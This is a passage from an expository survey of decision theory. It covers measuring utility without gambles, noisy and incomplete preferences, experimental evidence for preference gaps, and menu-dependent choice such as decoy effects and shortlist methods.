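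*f*(2,200) − *f*(2,000) = *g*(45) − *g*(60) = *f*(2,500) − *f*(2,200).

Each raise makes up for the same 15 minutes, so the raise from 2,000 to 2,200 is worth as much to her as the raise from 2,200 to 2,500. An experimenter could continue this way and mark steps of equal value to her along the whole pay scale, without offering her any gambles.

This method is called *additive conjoint measurement*. It works only if using a different stretch of commute as the ruler gives the same result. Suppose 2,000 with a 25-minute commute is exactly as good to her as 2,200 with 45 minutes. The raise from 2,000 to 2,200 then makes up for this longer stretch too, so the raise from 2,200 to 2,500 must do the same, and 2,200 with 25 minutes must be exactly as good as 2,500 with 45. If she wants 2,700 instead, no sum of the form *f* + *g* fits her preferences, even if she ranks every job.

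Debreu proved in 1960 that when attributes vary continuously, a general version of this test, called *double cancellation*, is enough to guarantee an additive scale. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave an algebraic version, which replaces continuity with the assumption that a change in one attribute can always be exactly offset by a change in the other. With three or more attributes that all matter, a simpler condition is enough, namely that how the agent trades some of them against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. In each case, the resulting scale is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

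The shopper whose utility for *a* apples and *p* pears was *a* × *p*⁴ has such a scale, because the logarithm of her utility is log *a* + 4 log *p*. On this scale, going from one apple to two is worth as much as going from two to four. But the original product describes her choices equally well, and there both steps double her utility, so the second adds twice as much as the first. This scale too is therefore cardinal only relative to a form, in this case a sum.

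The harder problem is finding attributes that are independent. For a goat, dry hay may be worth much more when there is also water. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, considers measuring how good a life is by adding up contributions from health, pollution, house size, education and food quality. She thinks independence is implausible in this example, and that the main challenge for the method is finding a more plausible example.

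### Noisy choice

When an agent does not always choose the same way, how often it chooses one option over another might also measure the distance between them on its utility scale. Tversky's student, who took one gamble over another 15 times out of 20, might have been closer to indifferent about that pair than about one where he was more consistent.

The most common formula for it is the logistic rule,

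*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))).

Under this rule, the difference in utility between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first over the second. If an agent takes *a* over *b* 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the distance is about 1. Suppose it also takes *b* over *c* 73% of the time. Distances add, so *a* is about 2 units above *c*, and the agent should take *a* over *c* about 88% of the time. If it does so only 75% of the time, the rule is wrong for that agent.

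Other formulas give other distances. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the predicted figure is 89% instead of 88%, and it would take thousands of choices to tell the two apart. If the probability rises in proportion to the distance, each 73% is 23 points above an even split, so the prediction is 96%. The relative sizes of the gaps also depend on the formula. Suppose a goat chooses hay over shade 60% of the time and water over hay 90% of the time. The second gap is 5.4 times the first under the logistic rule, 5.1 times under the normal rule and 4 times under the proportional rule.

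With enough options, a theorist could avoid picking a formula by assuming only that a higher frequency always means a larger distance, and then checking that the distances add up. Baccelli and Mongin report a counterexample to this weaker assumption, from a letter the statistician Leonard Savage wrote to Luce. A boy can hardly choose between a pony and either of two bicycles. He leans slightly towards the pony over the ordinary bicycle, and slightly towards the better bicycle over the pony. But he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If each slight leaning is a 55% frequency, the logistic rule predicts that he will take the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time. Any rule that treats frequencies as distances fails in the same way, because two small distances can't add up to a large one.

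Savage's example suggests that choice frequencies also depend on how easy the options are to compare. Two bicycles are easy to compare because their differences all favor the same one, whereas a bicycle and a pony differ in almost every respect. Luce and Suppes discussed the example at length in 1965 and acknowledged that they could not fully account for it.

The method also requires noise that makes choice frequencies depend on the size of the utility gaps. If a goat always takes the better option, its choices reveal only its ranking, however large or small the gaps are. And if the ranking itself changes from day to day, as with the professor who teaches in three buildings, then choosing one place 73% of the time may mean that she strongly prefers it on 73% of days and strongly prefers the other on the rest.

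### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Suppose a man is indifferent between 25 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. His lottery utilities for 0, 25 and 100 dollars are 0, ½ and 1. One explanation is that the first 25 dollars matter as much to him as the next 75. Another is that every dollar matters equally and he dislikes risk. Both explanations fit all his choices between gambles, so we cannot tell from those choices which one is correct.

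After von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem appeared, economists argued for years about what the distances on its utility scale meant. Some thought the theorem had brought back the measurable satisfaction of nineteenth-century economics. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), argued that the old and the new utility were different quantities. The older economists meant the satisfaction a person gets, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers predict which gambles a person takes. The two scales might differ even for someone who satisfies every condition of the theorem.

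Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a more general argument in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin defend it. Rearranging an inequality between two even-chance gambles,

½*u*(*w*) + ½*u*(*z*) > ½*u*(*y*) + ½*u*(*x*),

gives *u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*). It is tempting to read the second line as "the agent prefers *w* to *x* more strongly than *y* to *z*". But the algebra can't add a meaning that the conditions behind the scale did not have, and those conditions concern only how the agent ranks lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the differences reflect attitudes to risk unless someone adds, and justify, further conditions linking them to strength of preference. They make the same objection to scales based on noisy choice.

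The economist John Harsanyi made the issue important in ethics. He argued that, under certain conditions, the overall good is a sum of individuals' lottery utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that the overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Sen, who called these utilities "V-values", objected that they are useful for predicting choices under uncertainty, but "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. Harsanyi replied that avoiding the word "welfare" for them would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

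John Weymark developed Sen's objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). If a person's lottery utilities put outcomes in the right order, so does any increasing function of them. Lottery utilities give a lottery's value as an average, but that alone doesn't show that they measure well-being. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse have since identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen ignored, but he does not accept that it answers the objection on normative grounds.

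Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact scale that his measure could contradict. She compares it to the size of boxes. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Doubling the side multiplies the face area by four and the volume by eight, so we can't say whether a box twice as big needs a door twice as wide until someone chooses a meaning. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi could legitimately choose lottery utility as its measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison with temperature, which was only an ordering of hotter and colder until thermometry gave it a scale.

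Greaves's argument would be weaker if people already had a definite scale of how much better one thing is than another. She discusses a few ways to construct such a scale without lotteries, such as counting the distinct levels of happiness between two states, or using whatever quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness. She considers the assumptions behind the first highly doubtful, and the second depends on unsettled neuroscience.

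Baccelli and Mongin think choices can reveal strength of preference directly if they are choices between exchanges. Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested this in 1955 with the example of a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer. If she chooses to trade the toaster for a waffle iron rather than the waxer for a blender, the first trade is the larger improvement to her. But the value of a waffle iron to her may depend on whether she still has a toaster, and to compare losses, an experimenter has to force her to make trades she would rather refuse. Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried this method. Even this scale is only relatively cardinal, since ratios of suitably chosen numbers could represent her choices as well as differences do.

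Two of these methods can give different distances for the same person. Suppose the man with the 25 dollars is choosing between jobs by daily bonus and commute, and each extra 25 dollars, from 0 up to 100, exactly makes up for a commute of 50 minutes instead of 40. Then 25 dollars is a quarter of the way from 0 to 100 on the scale that conjoint measurement gives him, and halfway on the scale from his gambles. On Greaves's view, either scale could be an acceptable way to make "how much better" precise, just as either side or volume could for boxes. Baccelli and Mongin would take his gambles as evidence about how he feels about risk. On either view, his choices don't determine one set of distances until someone decides which kind of choice measures them.

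## Can an agent choose between options it has not ranked?

Someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music may still become a lawyer. An economist who infers her preferences from her choices will record that she finds law at least as good as music. The record would be the same if she had been indifferent between the two careers.

### A small improvement

Philosophers try to distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking with the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose an agent has offers of a law job, A, and a music job, B, and prefers neither. The law firm then improves its offer slightly, to A+, with a longer contract and more choice of cases. She prefers A+ to A, so if A had been exactly as good as B, transitivity would make A+ better than B. But many people in her position would still have no preference between A+ and B, which suggests that she was not indifferent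 between A and B.

Suppose an agent choosing between jobs scores each one for security and for creative freedom, and prefers one job to another only if it scores higher on at least one of these and no lower on the other.

| Job | Security | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| A+ | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 |

Law job A+ offers more security and more freedom than law job A, so she prefers A+. B offers less security but more freedom than either law job, so she does not rank it against either of them. Her preferences are transitive but incomplete.

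The coffee drinker who cannot taste half a spoon of sugar shows the same pattern for a different reason. The argument therefore works only if the agent can notice the differences between the options. That seems a safe assumption for the two jobs, because law and music are easy to tell apart.

### Taking an option that nothing beats

In 1997, Sen distinguished two meanings of "choosing well". An option is *best* if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. It is *unbeaten* (Sen's word was "maximal") if nothing else on the menu is better. With complete preferences, every unbeaten option is also a best one. If some options are unranked, a menu may have no best option, but a finite menu always has an unbeaten one if the preferences are transitive. For example, if A and B are unranked and are the only options, both are unbeaten and neither is best. If the menu also includes A+, which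 is better than A but unranked against B, then A+ and B are unbeaten and A is not.

Sen applied this to Buridan's ass, which in the old story starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Even if the ass could not rank the haystacks, it preferred either one to starving, so starving was the only option that was worse than another.

If the woman takes an unbeaten job, her choice of A over B reveals only that she does not prefer B. Her choices are still fairly orderly. They satisfy contraction and gamma, but they break expansion, since she would take either A or B from the pair, but only B stays acceptable once A+ is available. (Over several decisions she would need more care, because she could swap A+ for B and then B for A.)

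Her choice function is identical to the coffee drinker's, so we need something else to tell which of them has gaps in her preferences. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed in 2006 that observers should look at third options. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, both should compare the same way with every other option. But A+ beats A and does not beat B, so the coffee drinker has gaps too by that standard. Applying this standard is partly a decision about how to use the word "indifferent".

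An observer usually sees a person take one option from each menu and doesn't learn which others the person would have accepted. If an agent ranked nothing, no option would be worse than another, so any choices would be consistent with maximizing an incomplete preference. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, developed tests for such data, but found that testing can be computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations.

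### Several utility functions instead of one

A single utility function ranks every pair of options it scores, so it cannot represent a pair that the agent has not ranked. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann examined what remained of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without completeness, the axiom he thought "perhaps the most questionable". He showed that, under a suitable continuity condition, there is still a utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected value than another whenever the agent prefers it. But one lottery can also have a higher expected value when the agent has no preference between the two. For example, utilities of 3 for A, 4 for A+ and 3.5 for B match all the woman's preferences, but they also rank B between the two law jobs, which she does not.

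Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a *set* of utility functions can represent such preferences exactly. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, and suppose the outcomes form a finite list (or, more generally, a compact set). Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that lottery *p* is at least as good as lottery *q* if and only if

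E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*,

where E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected utility of *p* according to *u*. If one function puts *p* ahead and another puts *q* ahead, the agent has not ranked them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the special case in which one function is enough.

For the three jobs, let each function in the set be a weighted average of the two scores, with weight *w* on security and 1 − *w* on freedom.

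| Job | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| A+ | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| B | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

If the set contains every weight from 0.2 to 0.8, A+ beats A at every weight, while B beats both law jobs at one end of the range and loses to both at the other. A law job that is improved enough, such as one with scores of 7 and 4, beats B at every weight in the range.

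The size of the gap also matters for the small-improvement argument. If the weights run only from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B are still unranked, but A+ now beats B at every weight. So a person who takes A+ over B without hesitation may still not have ranked A and B. An experimenter would have to try smaller and smaller improvements to rule that out.

### Unranked, on a par, or just unclear?

Raz took it as a mark of incommensurability when slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. In his view, an agent facing such a pair can still act reasonably. Her reasons make both jobs eligible, and she simply chooses one.

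In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that people call two items "incommensurable" to mean either that no common unit measures both or that they cannot be compared. The first does not imply the second, because one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Chang also rejects the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, and believes they can also be *on a par*. The law job and the music job might be on a par, in which case they are comparable.

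Chang's best-known argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A hopeless painter is clearly less creative than Mozart. Suppose we improve the painter a little at a time until he matches Michelangelo. According to Chang, one small improvement in a single respect cannot turn a pair that we can compare into one that we cannot, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart. If neither is more creative, and a small improvement to one would not make him more creative than the other, then they are not equal either, so they must be on a par.

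The rule with two job scores violates Chang's principle. Under that rule, a law job scoring 2 for both security and freedom is worse than B, but raising its security score to 2.1 leaves it unranked against B. Someone who thinks real preferences work like that will not accept her argument. Premises about small steps are also risky in general, since similar reasoning would show that losing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald.

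Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability matters because choices often need a comparison to justify them. If a judge gives a piano prize to one of two finalists and nobody can compare their musical talent, the judge has no answer to the loser's complaint. Raz would be less worried, at least about a choice between careers.

Broome suggests that such cases are vague. On his view, "the law job is better than the music job" may be neither true nor false, like "he is bald" said of a man with thinning hair. He imagines a series of law jobs that improve gradually from clearly worse than B to clearly better. The hard cases form a zone in between, and its edges are presumably blurred. If the jobs in this zone were definitely unranked, a job near the upper edge would definitely not be worse than B, but it would be unclear whether it was better. Broome argues that such a job must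 be better, since there is something to be said for ranking it above B and nothing for the reverse, so its position would not be unclear after all. A zone of definitely unranked jobs therefore cannot have blurred edges, and Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. Several philosophers deny that a claim must be true because there is something to be said for it and nothing for the reverse.

A set of utility functions fits Broome's view just as well as Raz's, because each function can be one acceptable way to make "better" precise.

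The woman might also have a complete ranking and not know what it is. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant mountains is taller still could not tell if one of them grew by a metre. This explains her uncertainty, but it explains her choices less well. If she thinks A is equally likely to be much better or much worse than B, by the same amount, then A and B have equal expected utility and A+ has more. An agent who maximises expected utility would then take A+. To remain undecided, she must also be unable to assign probabilities to the possible rankings.

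*The Case for Comparability* (2023), by the philosophers Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, gives the most general defence of comparability. It argues that for every comparative expression in natural language, including "better than", any two things the expression applies to are comparable. Part of the case is that comparability explains why some inferences seem obviously valid. If Ann is a good candidate and Ben is not, it seems to follow that Ann is the better candidate. But if the two could be incomparable, it seems that the standard for "good" could be one that Ann met and Ben did not, even though Ann was not better. The paper's conclusion is about what is better, however, and a person can fail to form a preference between two jobs even if one of them is in fact better.

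### What the gaps cost when lotteries are added

Incomplete preferences force a choice between two plausible principles about risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She would be glad to gain one of each, but she has no preference either way about gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or about gaining four oranges and losing two apples. Suppose a coin toss decides which of those two trades she makes. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she wants. Yet either result gives her a trade that she does not prefer to keeping what she has.

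Under Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*, an agent can prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This rules out preferring the toss. But Lederman shows that if she is neutral about risk when only one fruit is at stake, independence (the condition Allais's choices break) requires her to prefer the toss.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good to her as no change. The same goes for four oranges.
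2. By independence, an even mixture of those two gambles is also as good as no change. It has four equally likely outcomes: four apples more, four apples fewer, four oranges more and four oranges fewer.
3. Add four oranges to the outcome in which she loses apples, and four apples to the outcome in which she loses oranges. The lottery is now better than no change.
4. In two of the outcomes she now gains four oranges, and she loses either four apples or none. By independence, she can replace those two with a gain of four oranges and a loss of two apples. She can likewise replace the other two with a gain of four apples and a loss of two oranges.
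5. That leaves the original coin toss, which must therefore be better than no change.

Assuming risk neutrality simplifies the arithmetic, but Lederman proves similar results for people who are risk-averse within a single fruit. The conflict does not arise when preferences are complete, because Negative Dominance then follows from the much weaker rule that one lottery is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best.

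Anyone who represents preferences with a set of utility functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok do, keeps independence and usually has to accept the toss. There is some reason to accept it, because the toss is a good bet under each weighting of the fruit. If an apple has weight 0.2 and an orange 0.8, the two trades are worth −0.8 and 2.8. If the weights are swapped, so are the values. The toss is worth 1 on average either way, although which outcome is better for her depends on the weighting.

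Lederman also explores keeping Negative Dominance and weakening independence instead. He shows that the two are consistent if independence applies only when the agent can compare all the outcomes involved with one another. He has not found a simple formula that represents preferences satisfying both conditions.

Some stronger versions of Negative Dominance fail. Let B+ be a music job with scores of 3 and 6, and suppose one coin toss determines which job each of two packages gives. The first package gives A on heads and B on tails, and the second gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the woman has not ranked the two jobs that the packages would give her. But the second package is better, because it offers an even chance of A+ or B+ instead of an even chance of A or B. Negative Dominance permits her to prefer it because she prefers A+ to A.

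### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 balls that were red or black. Participants won 15 euros if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. The number of red balls in the first urn was known and fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five across the choices. The second urn had an unknown mixture, which a colleague had chosen and sealed. Participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

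Someone with a single estimate of her chances in the unknown urn should give that answer at most once, because each step changes her chances in the other urn by five percentage points. About half the participants gave it more than once. Thick indifference like the coffee drinker's could explain this, so Cettolin and Riedl ran another experiment in which people chose between gambles with known odds and a sure payment. Those participants hardly ever gave the answer more than once, so they evidently noticed a difference of five balls when the odds were known.

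They might still have chosen the random device because they liked it, perhaps as a hedge against the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl later tested this by measuring what people would pay to randomise, as *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) explains. Someone who prefers randomising should be willing to pay something for it, but someone who merely cannot rank the urns has no reason to. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports that about half of the people with the repeated pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete. About a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Only about half of all participants had shown the pattern, so roughly a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

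Halevy and colleagues used bets on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so any difficulty in choosing must come from beliefs, not tastes. For each bet, participants stated what known chance of winning they considered equally good, and they could give a range instead of a single number. They could also mix the two bets. Stating a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then mixing them evenly contradicts even very flexible models of complete preferences. Many choices fitted ordinary expected utility with definite beliefs. Many of the others were incompatible with the flexible models too.

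In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let 639 online participants say that they did not know how they ranked two gambles. Participants could also rank either gamble higher or rank them the same. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one paid $9 if it was not a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignoring any comparison marked "don't know", and then pick a gamble for each of them from a new pair.

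Over 50 comparisons, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once. The answer was rare, given in 2.1% of comparisons with the first gamble and 3.3% with the second. It also seemed to mean something other than indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Indifference was more common when the gambles were similar, while "don't know" was more common when they were far apart, so a failure to notice small differences does not easily explain the "don't know" answers.

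Uncertainty about the odds might keep a person from ranking the gambles, but it explained few of the unranked pairs. If she cares only about the average payout, the two gambles above are equal when the chance of a verb is about 36%, so she cannot rank them if she can only place that chance between 30% and 50%. Yet among people who said they were sure of the odds, 36% still had at least one unranked pair, compared with 43% of the others. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% had at least one. Most unranked pairs therefore seem to come from how people weigh the payoffs and risks.

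The same 639 people also made every comparison without the option to answer "don't know" or "the same". Their forced choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time, against 1.7% for the strict preferences they had stated freely, and reversed 14% of those strict preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals may reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. That figure is too high, because a person with a complete ranking who slipped at random 14% of the time would almost certainly reverse at least one of 50 choices. Stronger evidence is that people reversed themselves most on the comparisons where others most often said "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 across the two sets of gambles, though difficult comparisons may also produce more mistakes. Halevy and colleagues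 further object that the payment scheme does not guarantee that answering honestly is in participants' interest, and that someone who wanted a random choice could not indicate this to the algorithm.

Other experiments have avoided gambles. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let people choose between headsets or pay a small cost to decide later. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% put off at least one choice. For most of those who deferred and were not fully consistent, transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. But people may also delay to keep their options open or to learn what they like. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), Gerasimou let 138 people pick as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function,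 typically with more than three ties between different goods. This suggests that many people who would take either of two everyday products may be indifferent between them rather than unable to rank them.

### Comparing by one goal at a time

The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown think the difficulty is much more common than these experiments suggest. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, they consider a university that must hire one of two candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The committee can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. According to Walasek and Brown, there is no further scale of "academic quality" on which to compare 22 points of h-index with 3 points of teaching. If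 these two candidates are all it has to go on, the committee must base its decision on either research or teaching.

Walasek and Brown take the idea of such a *covering value* from Chang, who uses it differently. She holds that most covering values have several components. Philosophical talent, for instance, includes originality and clarity, and a judge can weigh them together. Walasek and Brown accept this within a single value such as teaching, where extraversion can make up for a lack of conscientiousness. They deny that research and teaching can be weighed together in the same way.

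Their evidence is mostly indirect. They acknowledge that it is hard to "prove a negative", and argue that many puzzling patterns in people's choices are less surprising if there is no universal scale. Conjoint measurement offers a more direct test. If a committee's trade-offs between citations and teaching were consistent enough to pass double cancellation, that would be good evidence that the committee had an exchange rate between the two.

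A committee without one could still rank the candidates on each criterion and combine the rankings. But with three candidates and three criteria, the majority verdicts can form a cycle, as the professor's choices of meeting place did. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few modest conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. Walasek and Brown therefore expect people who choose this way to be inconsistent.

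Chang describes an easier way to decide. Someone choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses may not know which she would enjoy more, so she decides by novelty and goes to the concert. She has ranked the two evenings by novelty but still not by pleasure.

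## What if the choice depends on what else is on offer?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that reasonable people break his own contraction condition by refusing an option they would have taken from a longer menu. In his view, nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

### The last apple and the better kitchen

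A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Call taking nothing *x* and the two apples *y* and *z*. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, give Sen's formal version of the example:

*C*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*} and *C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}.

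Here *C* is her choice function. She takes *y* when all three options are available, so by contraction she should still take *y* when *z* is gone, but she doesn't.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an older example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on games and decisions. A restaurant's menu lists only steak and fish, and a customer orders fish. When the waiter says that the kitchen also has frogs' legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak. He doesn't trust a mediocre restaurant with a steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frogs' legs and snails. He chooses steak from the four dishes but not when the only options are steak and fish, so his choices break contraction too.

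Neither person seems irrational once we know their reasons. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the guest's norm can't be stated without mentioning the menu, because an apple is the last one only in relation to what else is in the basket. The diner, by contrast, cares about the quality of his steak and uses the menu only as evidence of it.

If a friend had told the diner beforehand that the kitchen was excellent, he would presumably have ordered steak from the short menu, and the frogs' legs would have made no difference. Learning more about the apple would not have the same effect on the guest, unless she learned that there were more in the kitchen.

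### A decoy that few people want

The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described a pattern in 1982 that is harder to defend. Suppose a shop sells a cheap television with a fair picture and an expensive one with a sharp picture. It then adds a *decoy*, a third set that costs more than the expensive one and has a slightly worse picture, though still a better one than the cheap set's. The researchers found, for products such as cars, beers and restaurants, that adding such a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option that is better than it in both respects, which here is the expensive set. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect* or decoy effect.

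Suppose that 50 of 100 shoppers choose the expensive television when the only alternative is the cheap one, and 60 of the same 100 choose it when the decoy is also on offer. At least ten of them must have switched from the cheap television to the expensive one because of the decoy, even though they didn't buy it.

A ranking that changes from day to day can't explain this, although it could explain the professor's cyclical choices of meeting place. Anyone who ranks the expensive set first among three still ranks it first when one of the other two is removed. So if people choose by such rankings, adding an option can't raise the share who choose an existing one. This holds for any mixture of rankings, including those of different people.

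The shoppers also seem to lack a reason like the guest's or the diner's. No norm favours choosing a television because it is better than the decoy. They might learn something from the decoy about what a sharp picture usually costs, but that explanation is less convincing if they already know everything relevant about both sets.

It is unclear how often the decoy effect occurs outside stylised experiments. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it mostly appears when every attribute is given as a number, such as a durability rating for a toaster oven. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option beats the decoy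 and don't already have a strong preference.

Later studies cast doubt on how robust the effect is. Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling (2018) found conditions in which a decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. Jennifer Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett (2021) reported an effect of about zero in choices meant to resemble everyday ones. The size of the effect evidently depends on how an experimenter presents the options, so there is no single figure for how much a decoy helps. Decoy experiments are good evidence that people can violate contraction when they choose between rows of numbers, but much weaker evidence that they do so in shops.

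### A different ranking for different menus

It takes two rankings to explain the diner's choices. He ranks fish above steak when there are no frogs' legs on the menu, and steak above fish when there are. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) generalises this idea. A set of rankings explains an agent's choices if every option the agent takes is the best on its menu according to at least one of the rankings.

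With no limit on the number of rankings, this approach can explain any pattern of choices, because each menu can have its own ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number that works. *N* rankings are always enough for *N* options. Each ranking puts a different option first, so the ranking that puts the agent's chosen option first explains the choice.

A small change to this construction reduces the number of rankings to *N* − 1. We pick an option *b* that the agent does not take when everything is available. For every other option, we write a ranking with that option first and *b* second.

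- If the agent takes an option other than *b*, the ranking with that option on top explains the choice.
- If the agent takes *b*, some option must be missing from the menu, because the agent doesn't take *b* from the full one. In the ranking with the missing option on top, *b* is the best of those available.

The diner with steak, fish and frogs' legs has three options, so two rankings explain his choices. But two rankings would explain any choices from those dishes, even random ones, whereas one ranking fits only 6 of the 24 choice functions for three options.

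Finding that a few rankings explain someone's choices is informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as *N* grows, the share of choice functions that can be explained with fewer than *N* − 1 rankings approaches zero. With 20 dishes, the bound in their proof implies that fewer than two in a thousand choice functions can be explained with fewer than 19 rankings. If two rankings explained a diner's choices from every menu drawn from those dishes, we would learn a lot about the diner.

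Counting rankings can still misrepresent how a person chooses. Sen describes a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps so as not to look greedy. Her rule is simple and uses only one ordering, from the largest slice to the smallest. With four slices, numbered from 1 (the largest) to 4, no single ranking reproduces her choices, but these two do:

- 2, 1, 4, 3
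- 3, 4, 1, 2

She takes slice 2 when offered slices 1, 2 and 3, which the first ranking explains. She takes slice 3 when offered only 1 and 3, which the second ranking explains. One can check the other menus in the same way. But neither ranking describes anything she wants, and it would be odd to say that she uses one for some menus and the other for the rest.

Kalai and colleagues show that her rule requires log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, so 1,000 slices would require ten. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale follows an equally simple rule, but with 1,000 possible candidates it requires more than 800 rankings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude, and that the two-ranking account of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies.

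*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) avoids the extra rankings by representing a goal as a function of the whole decision. The function takes a description of which actions lead to which outcomes and returns the set of outcomes the agent considers good in that situation. Maximising a utility function is one such goal, and taking the second-largest slice is another. This describes the cake eater naturally, but the framework also allows arbitrary rules, so the description's content comes from the particular goal, not the framework.

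### The same criteria in the same order

An agent can also choose without a single ranking even if it treats every menu the same way. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) study agents who use one criterion to remove options from the menu and then a second to choose among the rest. They call this a *rational shortlist method*.

Their example is an arbitrator who must choose how to divide benefits. She first removes any division that another available division improves on for everyone, which economists call the Pareto criterion. Then she takes the fairest of those that remain. With made-up amounts for two people, and the smaller gap counting as fairer, three possible divisions are:

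| Division | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *b* | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| *c* | 5 | 9 | 4 |

One person does better under *a* and the other under *b*, so the Pareto criterion removes neither and she takes *a* as fairer. Between *b* and *c*, she takes *b* for the same reason. But *c* gives both people more than *a*, so she takes *c* over *a* without considering fairness. Her choices form a cycle of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

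When all three divisions are available, she rules out *a* because *c* is available, then takes *b* because it is fairer than *c*. She always reaches a decision by applying the same two criteria in the same order. Yet no ranking of the divisions fits her choices, so no utility function does either.

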